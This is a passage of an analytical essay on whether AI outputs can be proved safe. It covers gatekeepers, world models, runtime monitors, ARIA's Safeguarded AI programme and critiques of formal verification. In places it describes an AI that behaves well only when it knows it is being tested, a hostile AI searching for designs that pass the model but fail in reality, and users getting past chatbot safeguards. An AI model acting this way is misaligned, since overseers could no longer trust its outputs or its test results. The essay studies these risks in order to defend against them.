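Other entries on the list require more than an IP-oracle could provide even in principle. In one, an AI counts as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with infinite time and resources to study the world the AI made, would agree that it is aligned. PSPACE allows unlimited time but not unlimited memory. Another entry is a request for the shortest program that prints the list, to see what it would print as a twenty-first item. No method can find shortest programs in general, because it would have to determine which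 of the shorter candidates eventually print the list and which run forever. This request can easily be brought within PSPACE by limiting the memory that the candidates may use. The infinite reflection in the first entry can't be limited in the same way, because any finite version would be a different definition of alignment.

The list relies on the oracle to formalize questions, but Fischer doesn't. He says the main obstacle to using his device for AI alignment is the lack of mathematical definitions, a view close to Bob's.

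### What the proofs would cost

Questions about quantum systems of modest size are in PSPACE, even though a full description of such a system can be too large for any memory to hold. Describing 100 quantum objects with two states each generally takes 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰. But a program can calculate the probability of one outcome by going through every route to that outcome and adding up the contributions one at a time. This takes little memory, because the program stores only the current route and a running total. It would take far too long, though, since there may be about 10³⁰¹ routes if they can split in two at each of 1,000 steps. Chemists have much faster approximations, but a proof that used one would only establish facts about the approximation.

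Shamir's theorem limits the verifier's work but hardly limits the prover's. In the sum-check protocol, the honest prover has to add up the terms that the verifier avoids adding. By Goldreich's account of the standard method, the prover's first message about a 100-bit design requires about 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations of the formula, even when no variable has an exponent above 1. A computer doing a billion billion evaluations per second would need about 40,000 years, and a useful design would have far more than 100 bits.

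Cleverer methods can often avoid this, as SAT solvers do when they settle large formulas without trying every assignment. Fischer didn't know how much extra work proving an answer would take once the AI had found it. If proving were vastly harder than solving, even a very capable AI might be unable to take part, or a careful team might fall too far behind its competitors to catch up.

The following year, Couillard and colleagues answered this question for one family of methods. Their prover uses binary decision diagrams, which represent a logical formula as a branching diagram and merge repeated parts to save space. The polynomials the prover must send correspond to steps the solver performs anyway, so the extra time for the proof grows only in proportion to the solving time. In their experiments on standard benchmarks, the tool was competitive with leading solvers that give no proof. The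 verifier's running time was negligible, and the chance of error was at most one in ten billion.

So proving an answer needn't take much more computation than finding it. But finding an answer can still be impossible, because the solver fails when the diagrams grow too large, leaving nothing to prove. In the worst case, the prover's work has to grow exponentially unless P = PSPACE, which hardly any experts believe. P = PSPACE would mean that every question a computer can answer in limited memory also has a fast solution.

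*Doubly efficient* proofs also reduce the prover's work. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, considered someone who sends a long calculation to a stronger computer and wants to check the result without repeating the work. In earlier protocols, an honest prover could need more than polynomial time even when the calculation was easy. In their protocol, the prover's time is at most a fixed power of the size of the calculation. The verifier's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input, multiplied by a factor that depends mainly on the calculation's *depth*, the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

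Low depth is common in some kinds of work. A million numbers can be added in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on, in only 20 stages. A simulation of a charger over a million moments in time has a depth of at least a million, because each moment depends on the one before, so the verifier saves much less. (A later construction that Goldreich surveys handles long calculations if they need very little memory.)

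An AI could use such a proof to show that it had run a large test on a finished design and reported the result correctly. The proof would not make it easier to search through 2ⁿ possible designs. As Goldreich explains, if both prover and verifier run in polynomial time, anyone could answer the question in polynomial time by simulating both. Doubly efficient proofs therefore exist only for questions that are already tractable.

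Some tractable questions are useful to engineers, and for these the AI can prove absence cheaply. Suppose a factory earns €3 on each charger and €2 on each cable. It can make at most four items a day, of which at most three can be chargers. Three chargers and one cable earn €11. To prove that no plan earns more, write c for the number of chargers and k for the number of cables, double the first limit and add the second:

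$$2(c+k) + c \le 8 + 3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 3c + 2k \le 11.$$

That one line rules out every better plan. This problem is a *linear program*, meaning that its goal and limits are all sums of this kind. Every linear program that has a best plan also has a short proof like this one. Goemans and colleagues extend the idea so that when several plans tie for best, the prover must return a particular one and prove it has done so. Ignoring constant factors, checking the answer to a problem with a million variables and limits takes less than a hundredth as many steps as the fastest known way of solving it.

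Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for designing nanotechnology, or for most searches through designs. But someone who will accept any valid design needs proofs of absence only if her specification lets harmful designs through. Otherwise, the AI has to find only one design that works, and she can read the certificate, as mathematicians did with the Riemann proof.

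## The view that designs can be proved safe within a model of the world

Fischer's method determines which design an untrusted AI system can hand over, but someone still has to write down the physics that the design depends on. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals from researchers who think people can do this well enough to let AI systems run power grids and supply chains. Under these proposals, a program, often called a *gatekeeper*, must confirm that each of the AI's outputs is safe according to a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings before that output takes effect.

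Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They first argue that testing can show that an AI system misbehaves but can't show that it never will. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only if driving conditions stay the same. Other drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. An AI system that wanted to pass its tests could also recognize when it was being tested and behave well only then.

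The paper compares this situation to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, though bridge engineers lowered the failure rate with calculations, load tests and generous margins rather than formal proofs.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

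A guaranteed safe system has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence that, according to the world model, the AI's output meets the specification. For the charger, the world model is the bounds on heat, cooling and air, the specification is the 50 °C limit, and the verifier is the proof checker.

The paper's definition also says that the specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Most of the disagreement about guaranteed safe AI concerns the requirement for the world model.

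Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At the lowest level, developers have no world model, and their assumptions are implicit in the training data. The next level is a simulator that nobody can inspect, followed by machine-learned models of cause and effect that people test against scientific ones, and then by models that experts have fully audited. The level above that uses models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model, because the property holds in every possible world. For example, a proof that a sorting algorithm puts any list in order needs no facts about the physical world. One system can mix these levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a loose one of its customers.

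Specifications have a similar range, from the intuitions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people want. The nearer-term proposals are modest, such as requiring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. The paper also requires that an AI be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to do more once it has. An AI can completely satisfy "never exceed 50 °C" but not "earn as much money as possible".

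This arrangement has several advantages. It works however the AI was built, even if nobody can interpret the system. Once engineers have modelled a power grid, they can reuse the model to check each new AI system, so maintaining safety takes less work. Governments that distrust each other can run the same checker on the same proof. The assumptions are stated explicitly, so a regulator who reads "the air is at most 35 °C" can object that some garages get hotter.

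### From a plain yes to a bound on the risk

Some critics of the paper took "guaranteed" to mean a 0% chance of failure. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that proofs can also establish weaker claims.

The proof that the charger never exceeds 50 °C gives a yes-or-no result. If one charger in 2,000 leaves the factory with a blocked vent and the rest stay within the bounds of the model, the chance that a customer's charger overheats is at most 1 in 2,000 in any room up to 35 °C. This is a *sound bound*, meaning that the chance can't be higher if the model holds. The true chance may be lower, because a charger with a blocked vent might not overheat in a cold room.

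When nobody can prove a bound, a computer can estimate the risk by simulating random days in the charger's life and calculating the fraction on which it overheats. This fraction converges on the probability that the model implies, but only with unlimited computing. If a combination of faults arises on one day in ten million, a run of a million days has about a 90% chance of missing it. Ammann accepts that people can't trust such an estimate at any given moment, although it becomes more trustworthy as the computer keeps running.

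A formula can sometimes limit how common a failure could be when a finite simulation didn't find it. If a charger overheats on none of a million independent simulated days, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about three days in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 cover ordinary tests and automated attacks. Levels 6 and 7 cover results that hold only in the limit, and level 8 covers results with a formula for finite runs. Level 9 covers sound bounds and formal proofs, and level 10 covers proofs short enough for a person to read. They call for at least level 8 for a strong guarantee, although their definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. The stricter standard makes more sense for a decision that has to be made by a particular date.

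### Containing the truth without predicting it

Critics also object that every model differs from the world. Ammann agrees, but says that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. A *sound overapproximation* is a world model broad enough to include everything the real system can do.

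Write R for the set of all behaviours of the real charger, W for the behaviours that the world model allows, and S for those that stay within 50 °C. Then

$$R \subseteq W \quad\text{and}\quad W \subseteq S \quad\text{together give}\quad R \subseteq S.$$

The checker confirms that W lies inside S, but people have to establish by measurement and judgement that R lies inside W. The charger's model already has this form, since it doesn't specify the room temperature. The proof covers every charger that starts cooler than 48.75 °C, so it doesn't need the complete data about starting conditions that critics say a guarantee would require.

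Some quantities have no known probability. Nobody knows how likely an owner is to use the charger in a hot room, so the model allows any room temperature up to 35 °C and the verifier has to cover them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way. They doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both accurate and easy to interpret, so they would list actions a person might take and require the design to be safe for each. For the charger, a cautious engineer might include covering it with a blanket.

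The price of caution is that fewer designs pass. If the cooling carries away at least h watts per degree and the air is at most A degrees, a charger passes only if it gives off at most h(50 − A) watts:

| Least cooling per degree | Hottest air | Most heat a passing charger may give off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 W | 35 °C | 120 W |
| 6 W (dusty fins) | 35 °C | 90 W |
| 6 W | 45 °C | 30 W |
| 6 W | 50 °C | 0 W |

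The original charger, which gives off up to 110 W of heat, passes only in the first row. If heat is proportional to charging power, a charger that gives off up to 30 W takes more than three and a half times as long to fill the same battery. In the last row, no charger that gives off any heat passes, although many would be safe in most homes.

Ammann gives a biological example with the same drawback. She writes that a virus could be guaranteed not to infect people without simulating a human body. The test would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. To avoid this, she proposes developing antibodies against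 the risky proteins and refusing to synthesize only those that no antibody can neutralize, but she says that this is too hard at present.

She limits the approach to fields with solid science and little chaos. Power grids and supply chains qualify, but chatbots don't, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, doubts that useful overapproximations are feasible even with these limits.

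Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably. They argue that if such systems are possible, good enough world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only has to predict what matters to one plan, and can choose a plan that works under many conditions, while the defender's model has to contain everything relevant to the specification.

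The gap between R and W also matters more when the designer is hostile. A hostile AI would search the designs that behave well in W for one that behaves badly in reality. Ammann would require a proof that the design is the only one that meets the specification, so that the AI can only provide that design or give no answer, as in Fischer's method. Where that is too hard, people could limit how many designs qualify. The AI's choice among 1,000 equally acceptable designs conveys about ten bits of information.

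### Watching for the model to fail

Some models work well although nobody has shown that they contain the truth. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. According to Ammann, the approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no certified limit on its error. For such cases, she suggests a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. If they disagree, a simpler and more cautious backup controller takes over.

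A monitor can keep the charger safe even with dusty fins. Suppose it takes 500 joules to warm the charger by one degree. Then 110 W can warm it by at most 0.22 °C per second, even if the fins carry away no heat. The monitor reads the temperature every ten seconds and cuts the power at 47 °C. The charger can warm by at most 2.2 °C between readings, so it never gets above 49.2 °C, and with the power off it can only cool, since the air is at most 35 °C. This argument holds however dusty the fins are, provided that the sensor is accurate, the switch works and the figure of 500 joules is right.

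In a design called *black-box simplex*, a sophisticated controller, which might be an AI that nobody can interpret, runs the system while a simple one stands by as a backup. The verifier has to prove that after the next couple of steps the backup could still bring the system to safety. When the verifier can't prove this, the backup takes over. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the sophisticated controller will be safe indefinitely.

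Short time spans help for another reason. Suppose that a world model which has been right so far has at most a probability ε of going wrong at the next step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a plan proved safe over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in 10,000 per hour, this comes to 99.8% for a day but only about 42% for a year. They therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The value of ε has to be estimated from experience with the model, because it can't be proved within the model.

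Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He is right that the word "guaranteed" is too strong. But monitoring is logically compatible with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on R lying inside W, and a monitor can detect signs that it doesn't. A monitor can detect only what its sensors measure, so a single thermometer on the case would miss a hot spot inside.

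A backup controller also needs a safe state to return to. Switching off is fine for a charger but dangerous for a car on a motorway, which needs a backup that can steer it to the roadside. Releasing an organism into the wild may leave no safe state to return to.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

A year before the joint paper, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made stronger claims in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They wrote that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define exact limits on what may happen in them. They also argued that proof is the only way to control AI systems with at least human-level general intelligence, because even the most intelligent system can't do what is provably impossible.

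The proposal would start with *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a checkable proof that running it meets a specification. Chips would run only this kind of software. Drones, DNA synthesizers and chip factories would contain secure hardware that checks a formal rule before each action and erases its cryptographic keys if someone tampers with it. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would get this protection first, followed by the chips that run advanced AI. AI systems would discover useful algorithms, which people would have rewritten as ordinary code that a checker can handle, so most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks.

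Suppose terrorists want an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. Under this proposal, the design program, the data centre, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

Much of this requires only a model of digital devices. A rule that a drone flies only with a valid cryptographic signature, for example, involves no biology. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want design programs to reject any molecule that isn't "provably safe for humans", which would require a model of the human body. In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro later described a more modest safeguard for DNA synthesizers. A biosafety board might draw up a list of safe sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. The proof would then show only that the machine keeps to the list, and people would have to trust the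 board's judgment about which sequences are safe.

The claim about social systems has a similar weakness. People can state the rules of an election formally and prove that a machine counts the votes correctly, but the proof can't be used to predict how anyone will vote or who will take a bribe. Both men co-wrote the 2024 paper, which expresses doubt that precise and interpretable models of people are possible. It also notes that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the state of human cells, which scientists have to infer from data.

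Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge part of the problem in their list of open challenges. They write that a computation can approximate any physical system, but that someone still has to bound the errors. Until then, precise modelling of the physical world is a research goal, and the rest of their plan can't assume it has been achieved.

### What Gödel's completeness theorem promises

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to safety by appealing to Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his better-known incompleteness theorems. By the completeness theorem, if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation fits the axioms and violates the property. Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have only finitely many states. They conclude that any safety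 property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may well find out how.

This is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. Showing this doesn't require Gödel, because a list of every state the machine can reach would serve as a proof. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so the list could be far too long to write out, and there may be no shorter proof that anyone could find. A safety violation could be just as hard for an attacker to find.

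Axioms about a physical device rarely describe it completely. The charger with dusty fins is safe in a house that never gets warmer than 25 °C. But if the axioms allow air temperatures of up to 35 °C, they can't be used to prove that the charger is safe, because some chargers that satisfy them overheat. The owner could prove hers safe only by adding the house's 25 °C limit to the axioms.

An unsafe device can also have a valid proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door. A description of the chip as ones and zeros leaves out the capacitor, so a proof based on that description would be valid despite the back door. By Gödel's theorem, whatever follows from the axioms can be proved, but the people who write the axioms determine whether they include the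 capacitor.

Omohundro makes a more practical argument in his comment, which doesn't depend on Gödel. He says a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that capable AI systems will find its flaws. That is plausible for software, which often contains security holes that go unnoticed for decades.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government. David Dalrymple, the joint paper's first author, designed the programme. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

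The plan had three strands. The first was to produce the mathematics and software for writing world models and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects that share the goal of modelling a wide range of fields and soundly overapproximating them. The second was to train AI systems to use these tools, for which ARIA offered a single grant of £18 million, with applications due by 1 October 2025. The third was to try the approach on real problems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported in April that nine British teams would take part in this work.

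ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand that autumn. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that each new frontier model over the past year had been more capable than he expected. Training a special AI to use the tools seemed much less valuable if ordinary models would soon be able to use them. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. He now favoured a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control rely on.

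ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and supply chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had aimed to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that companies might hold back AI with dangerous uses, but they had made such AI openly available by the time ARIA dropped the funding round. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

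In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million would go to the tools instead. She also judged that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. This hurts Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which depends on worldwide standards for chips, more than it hurts a company that wants to check its own designs.

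The programme now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from 20 May, offered £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software and one independent team to attack it. They work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review. ARIA argues that software is a good place to start because an attacker who can only send bits through a wire has a limited set of options, which can be described. In the terms used above, it is easier to make W contain R. ARIA does not extend this claim to attacks that use deceived employees, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, and it cites an estimate that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from purely digital ones. It is funding attackers because, it says, a specification may be incomplete and assumptions may fail in use.

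None of this shows that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and the new thesis still lists power grids and medical devices as later targets. But the programme ends in 2027, so it may never seriously test the more ambitious claims. ARIA let the existing physical projects finish. The team working on one of them, about pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models, and is testing its tools with industrial partners.

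In mid-November 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the teams chosen in its first cybersecurity round. Applicants to the second round were due to hear on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that, outside the programme, Google DeepMind has used AI agents to prove key security properties for parts of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project. The proofs don't cover the whole app.

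## The view that proofs cannot reach physical outcomes

ARIA turned to software partly because software is easier to describe than the physical world. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that proofs can be extended much beyond software. They accept that a checker can confirm a theorem about a power station, but they don't believe the theorem can guarantee what the power station will do.

Computer scientists had a version of this argument about ordinary programs in the late 1980s. The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested, and people now dispute the question they left open as it applies to AI.

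### Fetzer's case against verifying programs

In 1969 C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, called programming an exact science and wrote that people could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program in a given environment from its text. *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a University at Buffalo bibliography of the debate, also quotes his more careful statement that if people proved the correctness of the hardware, the program and the compiler that translates it for the machine, their confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

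The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in *Program verification*, an article of 1988 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program in a computer's memory, which is part of a physical process. His argument has three steps:

1. Deduction alone gives certainty only about abstract objects.
2. A running computer is a physical object, and people can learn how it behaves only by observing it.
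3. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running computer will do.

For example, someone can prove that a program doubles any number it receives. Given 3, it should return 6, which a computer stores as 110 in binary. If a stray particle flips the last bit, the computer returns 111, which is 7, even though the proof is still valid.

Fetzer concluded that a general and completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". In the notation used for the charger, he accepted that people can prove M ⇒ S(d) but denied that they can prove M.

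Fetzer's article made many computer scientists furious. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter signed by ten of them, called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field claimed to offer absolute guarantees, so Fetzer had attacked a straw man. Fetzer replied that Hoare had claimed this. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he had argued only that people shouldn't pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program performs.

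### The answer that verification is applied mathematics

Barwise's 1989 column for mathematicians, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gave what became the main answer to this view. Physicists also prove theorems about models, and the theorems help them predict what real objects do because the models fit well enough. Whatever makes this possible for planets should also make it possible for computers. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, since people design computers and know how they work.

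He blamed much of the quarrel on what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the mistake of treating a model as the thing it models. A mathematician can safely ignore the difference while working on a proof, but has to remember it afterwards.

Fetzer did not object to verification of this kind, and in a later online discussion he insisted that he had always allowed for program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Both sides therefore accepted that a proof about a machine is only as reliable as the model it is based on.

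It is harder to tell whether anyone had really claimed more. A reader of Barwise's column pointed out that Hoare described computers as mathematical machines in 1986 but immediately added that "all the actual evidence" was against this view. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets people give up testing altogether. The view Fetzer attacked was not entirely imaginary, though. McCarthy (1989), one of the field's pioneers, says in his draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that the goal of program verification is to eliminate testing programs on individual cases, although he knew that a verified program could still fail because of faulty machines, inaccurate manuals or mistaken specifications, among other causes.

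The more lasting problem concerns the world outside the computer. McCarthy imagines an air traffic control program that receives requests to land, puts the planes in order and clears each one after the previous plane has left the runway. One specification could be that the program never clears a plane while its sensors report another on the runway. People can prove that the program meets this specification from its text and the rules of the programming language.

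Another specification could be that the planes land safely. To prove that, people would have to assume that the sensors are accurate, the radio works, the pilots obey, the planes function properly and no other aircraft are in the way. McCarthy compared the two specifications to ordering someone to do something and getting him to do it. He thought that a mathematical theory of pilots and planes could connect the two specifications, so that a proof of the program's behaviour would also prove that the planes land safely.

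Barwise was less hopeful about such theories. He wrote that many bugs in released programs come from situations the designers failed to anticipate, rather than from programming errors. A good model of a computer's surroundings might have to include what its users believe, what they want and how well they can handle a mouse. He thought this would be much harder than modelling the solar system.

### The lander's software and the landing

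Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of guaranteed safe AI applies this reasoning to the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing in Jezero Crater on Mars. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs. The landing succeeded, but PropCheck had not established that it would. A short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer, and the proof didn't cover the descent.

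Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. At those rates, 50 out of 100 missions would fail, ten of them because of software. If verification prevented those ten failures and nothing else went wrong on those missions, 40 would still fail.

These figures are too rough to give the odds for any particular lander, since the failure rate includes missions from the early years of space flight. They may also overstate what a tool like PropCheck can do. A program can meet its specification and still fail because the specification contained a wrong assumption about Mars, and the analysis might count that as a software failure.

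The example shows how little a proof about software covers, but it doesn't show that proofs can't cover more, because PropCheck's users never tried to prove anything about the descent. Dickson's better evidence is that nobody sells the kind of proof he doubts. A proof that a drone can't crash would be so valuable that some company would probably offer one if it were feasible. Developers of self-driving cars have had large budgets and strong reasons to seek such proofs. They use formal methods to check the car's internal models, but they don't guarantee that the car won't crash.

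This evidence is weaker than it was in 2024, because formal proofs now take much less work to write with AI. But Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, and thought modelling and specification were harder. He doubted that even AI as capable as a human expert would change that, since experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if a few million hours of expert work produced today's scientific models, a few billion more could produce much better ones. However, experiments also take time, and an AI system can't shorten a two-year trial by thinking faster.

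### Too complex to model and too detailed to measure

Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve people, whose bodies and minds are far too complex to model precisely. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms, which he describes as about the limit at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting the effects of a new virus might mean simulating the body for years. Even if human cells were as simple as the one in the experiment, modeling a body for one year would require about 10¹⁸ times as much simulation.

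A simulation also needs an accurate starting point. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At that level of detail, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes and describe only one person.

These numbers rule out a proof that works by simulating everything, but not a sound overapproximation, which doesn't need complete starting conditions. Steve Omohundro answered Dickson with the example of a weight on a spring. Write m for its mass, v for its speed, x for its distance from the resting point and k for the stiffness of the spring. Without friction, the total energy E stays constant:

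$$\tfrac12 mv^2+\tfrac12 kx^2=E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |x|\le\sqrt{\frac{2E}{k}}.$$

If the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 2 joules, the weight never moves more than 0.2 metres from its resting point. Nobody has to know its starting position or speed. The limit holds for as long as nothing adds energy, whereas a simulation covers only the period simulated.

Another commenter doubted that anything so simple exists for a complex mind made of neural networks. Omohundro agreed that such a system's detailed behaviour would be hard to predict, but thought people could still constrain it and prove that it stays within its limits. His spring example answers Dickson only where a system has some quantity, like energy, that people can bound easily and that determines whether the outcome is safe. A charger's temperature is such a quantity, but nobody has proposed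 one that determines whether a chatbot's answer will mislead its readers. Dickson points out that an answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so the modeller wouldn't know whose minds to include. A genuine photograph can mislead people too when someone presents it out of context.

Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. They have tested the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity extremely thoroughly, and he expects no surprises from either except at very high energies or in very strong gravity. A critic replied that nobody could use these theories alone to work out how water freezes under pressure. Engineers instead use approximations suited to particular materials and conditions, which they find by experiment. Another participant thought a powerful enough computer could derive water's freezing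 point from the theories, but he probably agreed with the critic about formal verification. Even if the fundamental laws are complete, a proof about a device must limit the error of every approximation used to get from those laws to the device's behavior.

### Moving the problem to the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, likes formal verification and thinks it belongs in a portfolio of safety methods. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that guaranteed safe AI doesn't solve the safety problem and has "just moved it around a bit", because its advocates still have to convince people that the world model is accurate enough and that the verifier is sound. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

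He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and the real world, and says that something can go wrong between any two of them. With the charger, people want nobody to get burned, and the specification says that the charger never exceeds 50 °C. The implementation is a set of fins and circuits, and the real charger sits in a dusty garage. The proof shows that the design meets the specification, but it can't establish that 50 °C is cool enough to touch or that the fins are clean.

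A proof that depends on physical assumptions can still be useful if those assumptions are easier to check than the outcome itself. Without the proof, an inspector would have to run the charger at many loads in many rooms, and she might still miss a bad combination. The proof reduces her task to confirming limits on the heat, the cooling and the air temperature. She can check the heat and the cooling on a bench, and print the air temperature limit in the manual.

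The advantage disappears when the assumptions are harder to check than the conclusion. Proving that a chatbot will mislead nobody would require a model of everyone who might read its answers. Building that model and finding good reasons to trust it would be most of the work. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strong for open-ended uses of AI but fairly weak for chargers.

He also objects to the idea of building verified software instead of generally capable AI. He likes verified software, but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks that people would still want done. If a company released an AI that only gave advice, someone could repeatedly ask it for the best next action and connect the answers to a robot, creating an AI that acts in the world.

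### Two claims about a DNA synthesizer

The example that both sides return to most often is a DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA to order. They often talk past each other because there are two very different things someone might want to prove:

- *The harmlessness claim:* this sequence is harmless to people.
- *The list claim:* this machine will not make anything on this list.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks Max Tegmark and Omohundro are proposing a proof of harmlessness, which he says would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson's figures about simulating the human body also concern harmlessness. One commenter complained that Dickson had attacked something nobody proposed, and said the actual proposal was for narrower checks, such as ensuring that synthesizers "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens".

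Advocates have proposed both. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that design programs reject any molecule that isn't provably safe for humans, and Dickson quotes a 2024 paper in which David Dalrymple and colleagues seek a limit on the risk from any given sequence. The critics were right to take the harmlessness claim seriously, but their objections to it don't apply to the list claim, which doesn't require a model of the body.

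For the list claim, the machine's program has to compare each order, which is a string of letters, with a finite list of strings. The theorem is an ordinary one about software, that if the program accepts an order, the order is not on the list. Experts use biology to write the list, and if they miss a dangerous sequence, the program will accept it. The list of approved sequences that Omohundro suggested would avoid this problem, but the machine would also refuse every useful new sequence until a board had reviewed it.

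Another commenter, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, drew the same distinction between two claims about software. A programmer can prove that her program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time, because this depends only on her program. It is far harder to prove that the program's harmless-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because she would need to know about every database the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs. The commenter thought that proving a piece of DNA harmless would be harder still, whereas some software engineers could in principle examine every line of the database's code.

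Even the list claim depends on some facts about the physical machine. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that her machine is the one described in the proof. Someone might have installed a back door, or the factory might have made a mistake. To find out, she might have to take the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access creates its own security risks. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but accepts that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Establishing these facts about the machine is still a much smaller task than modelling a human body.

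### Whether a probability bound is enough

Advocates also object that Dickson demands zero risk, when a proof could instead show that the risk is below some limit. Dickson acknowledged that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss probabilities at length, but replied that most of the results people want would need near certainty. A proof that a synthesizer makes a dangerous pathogen at most 1% of the time would reassure nobody, because one failure could be catastrophic and some people would be trying to cause it.

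His reply is convincing when an attacker can choose what to ask for. Suppose a screening program wrongly accepts one in a billion dangerous orders. If p(s) is the probability that it accepts a dangerous order s, and there are N such orders, the average is tiny:

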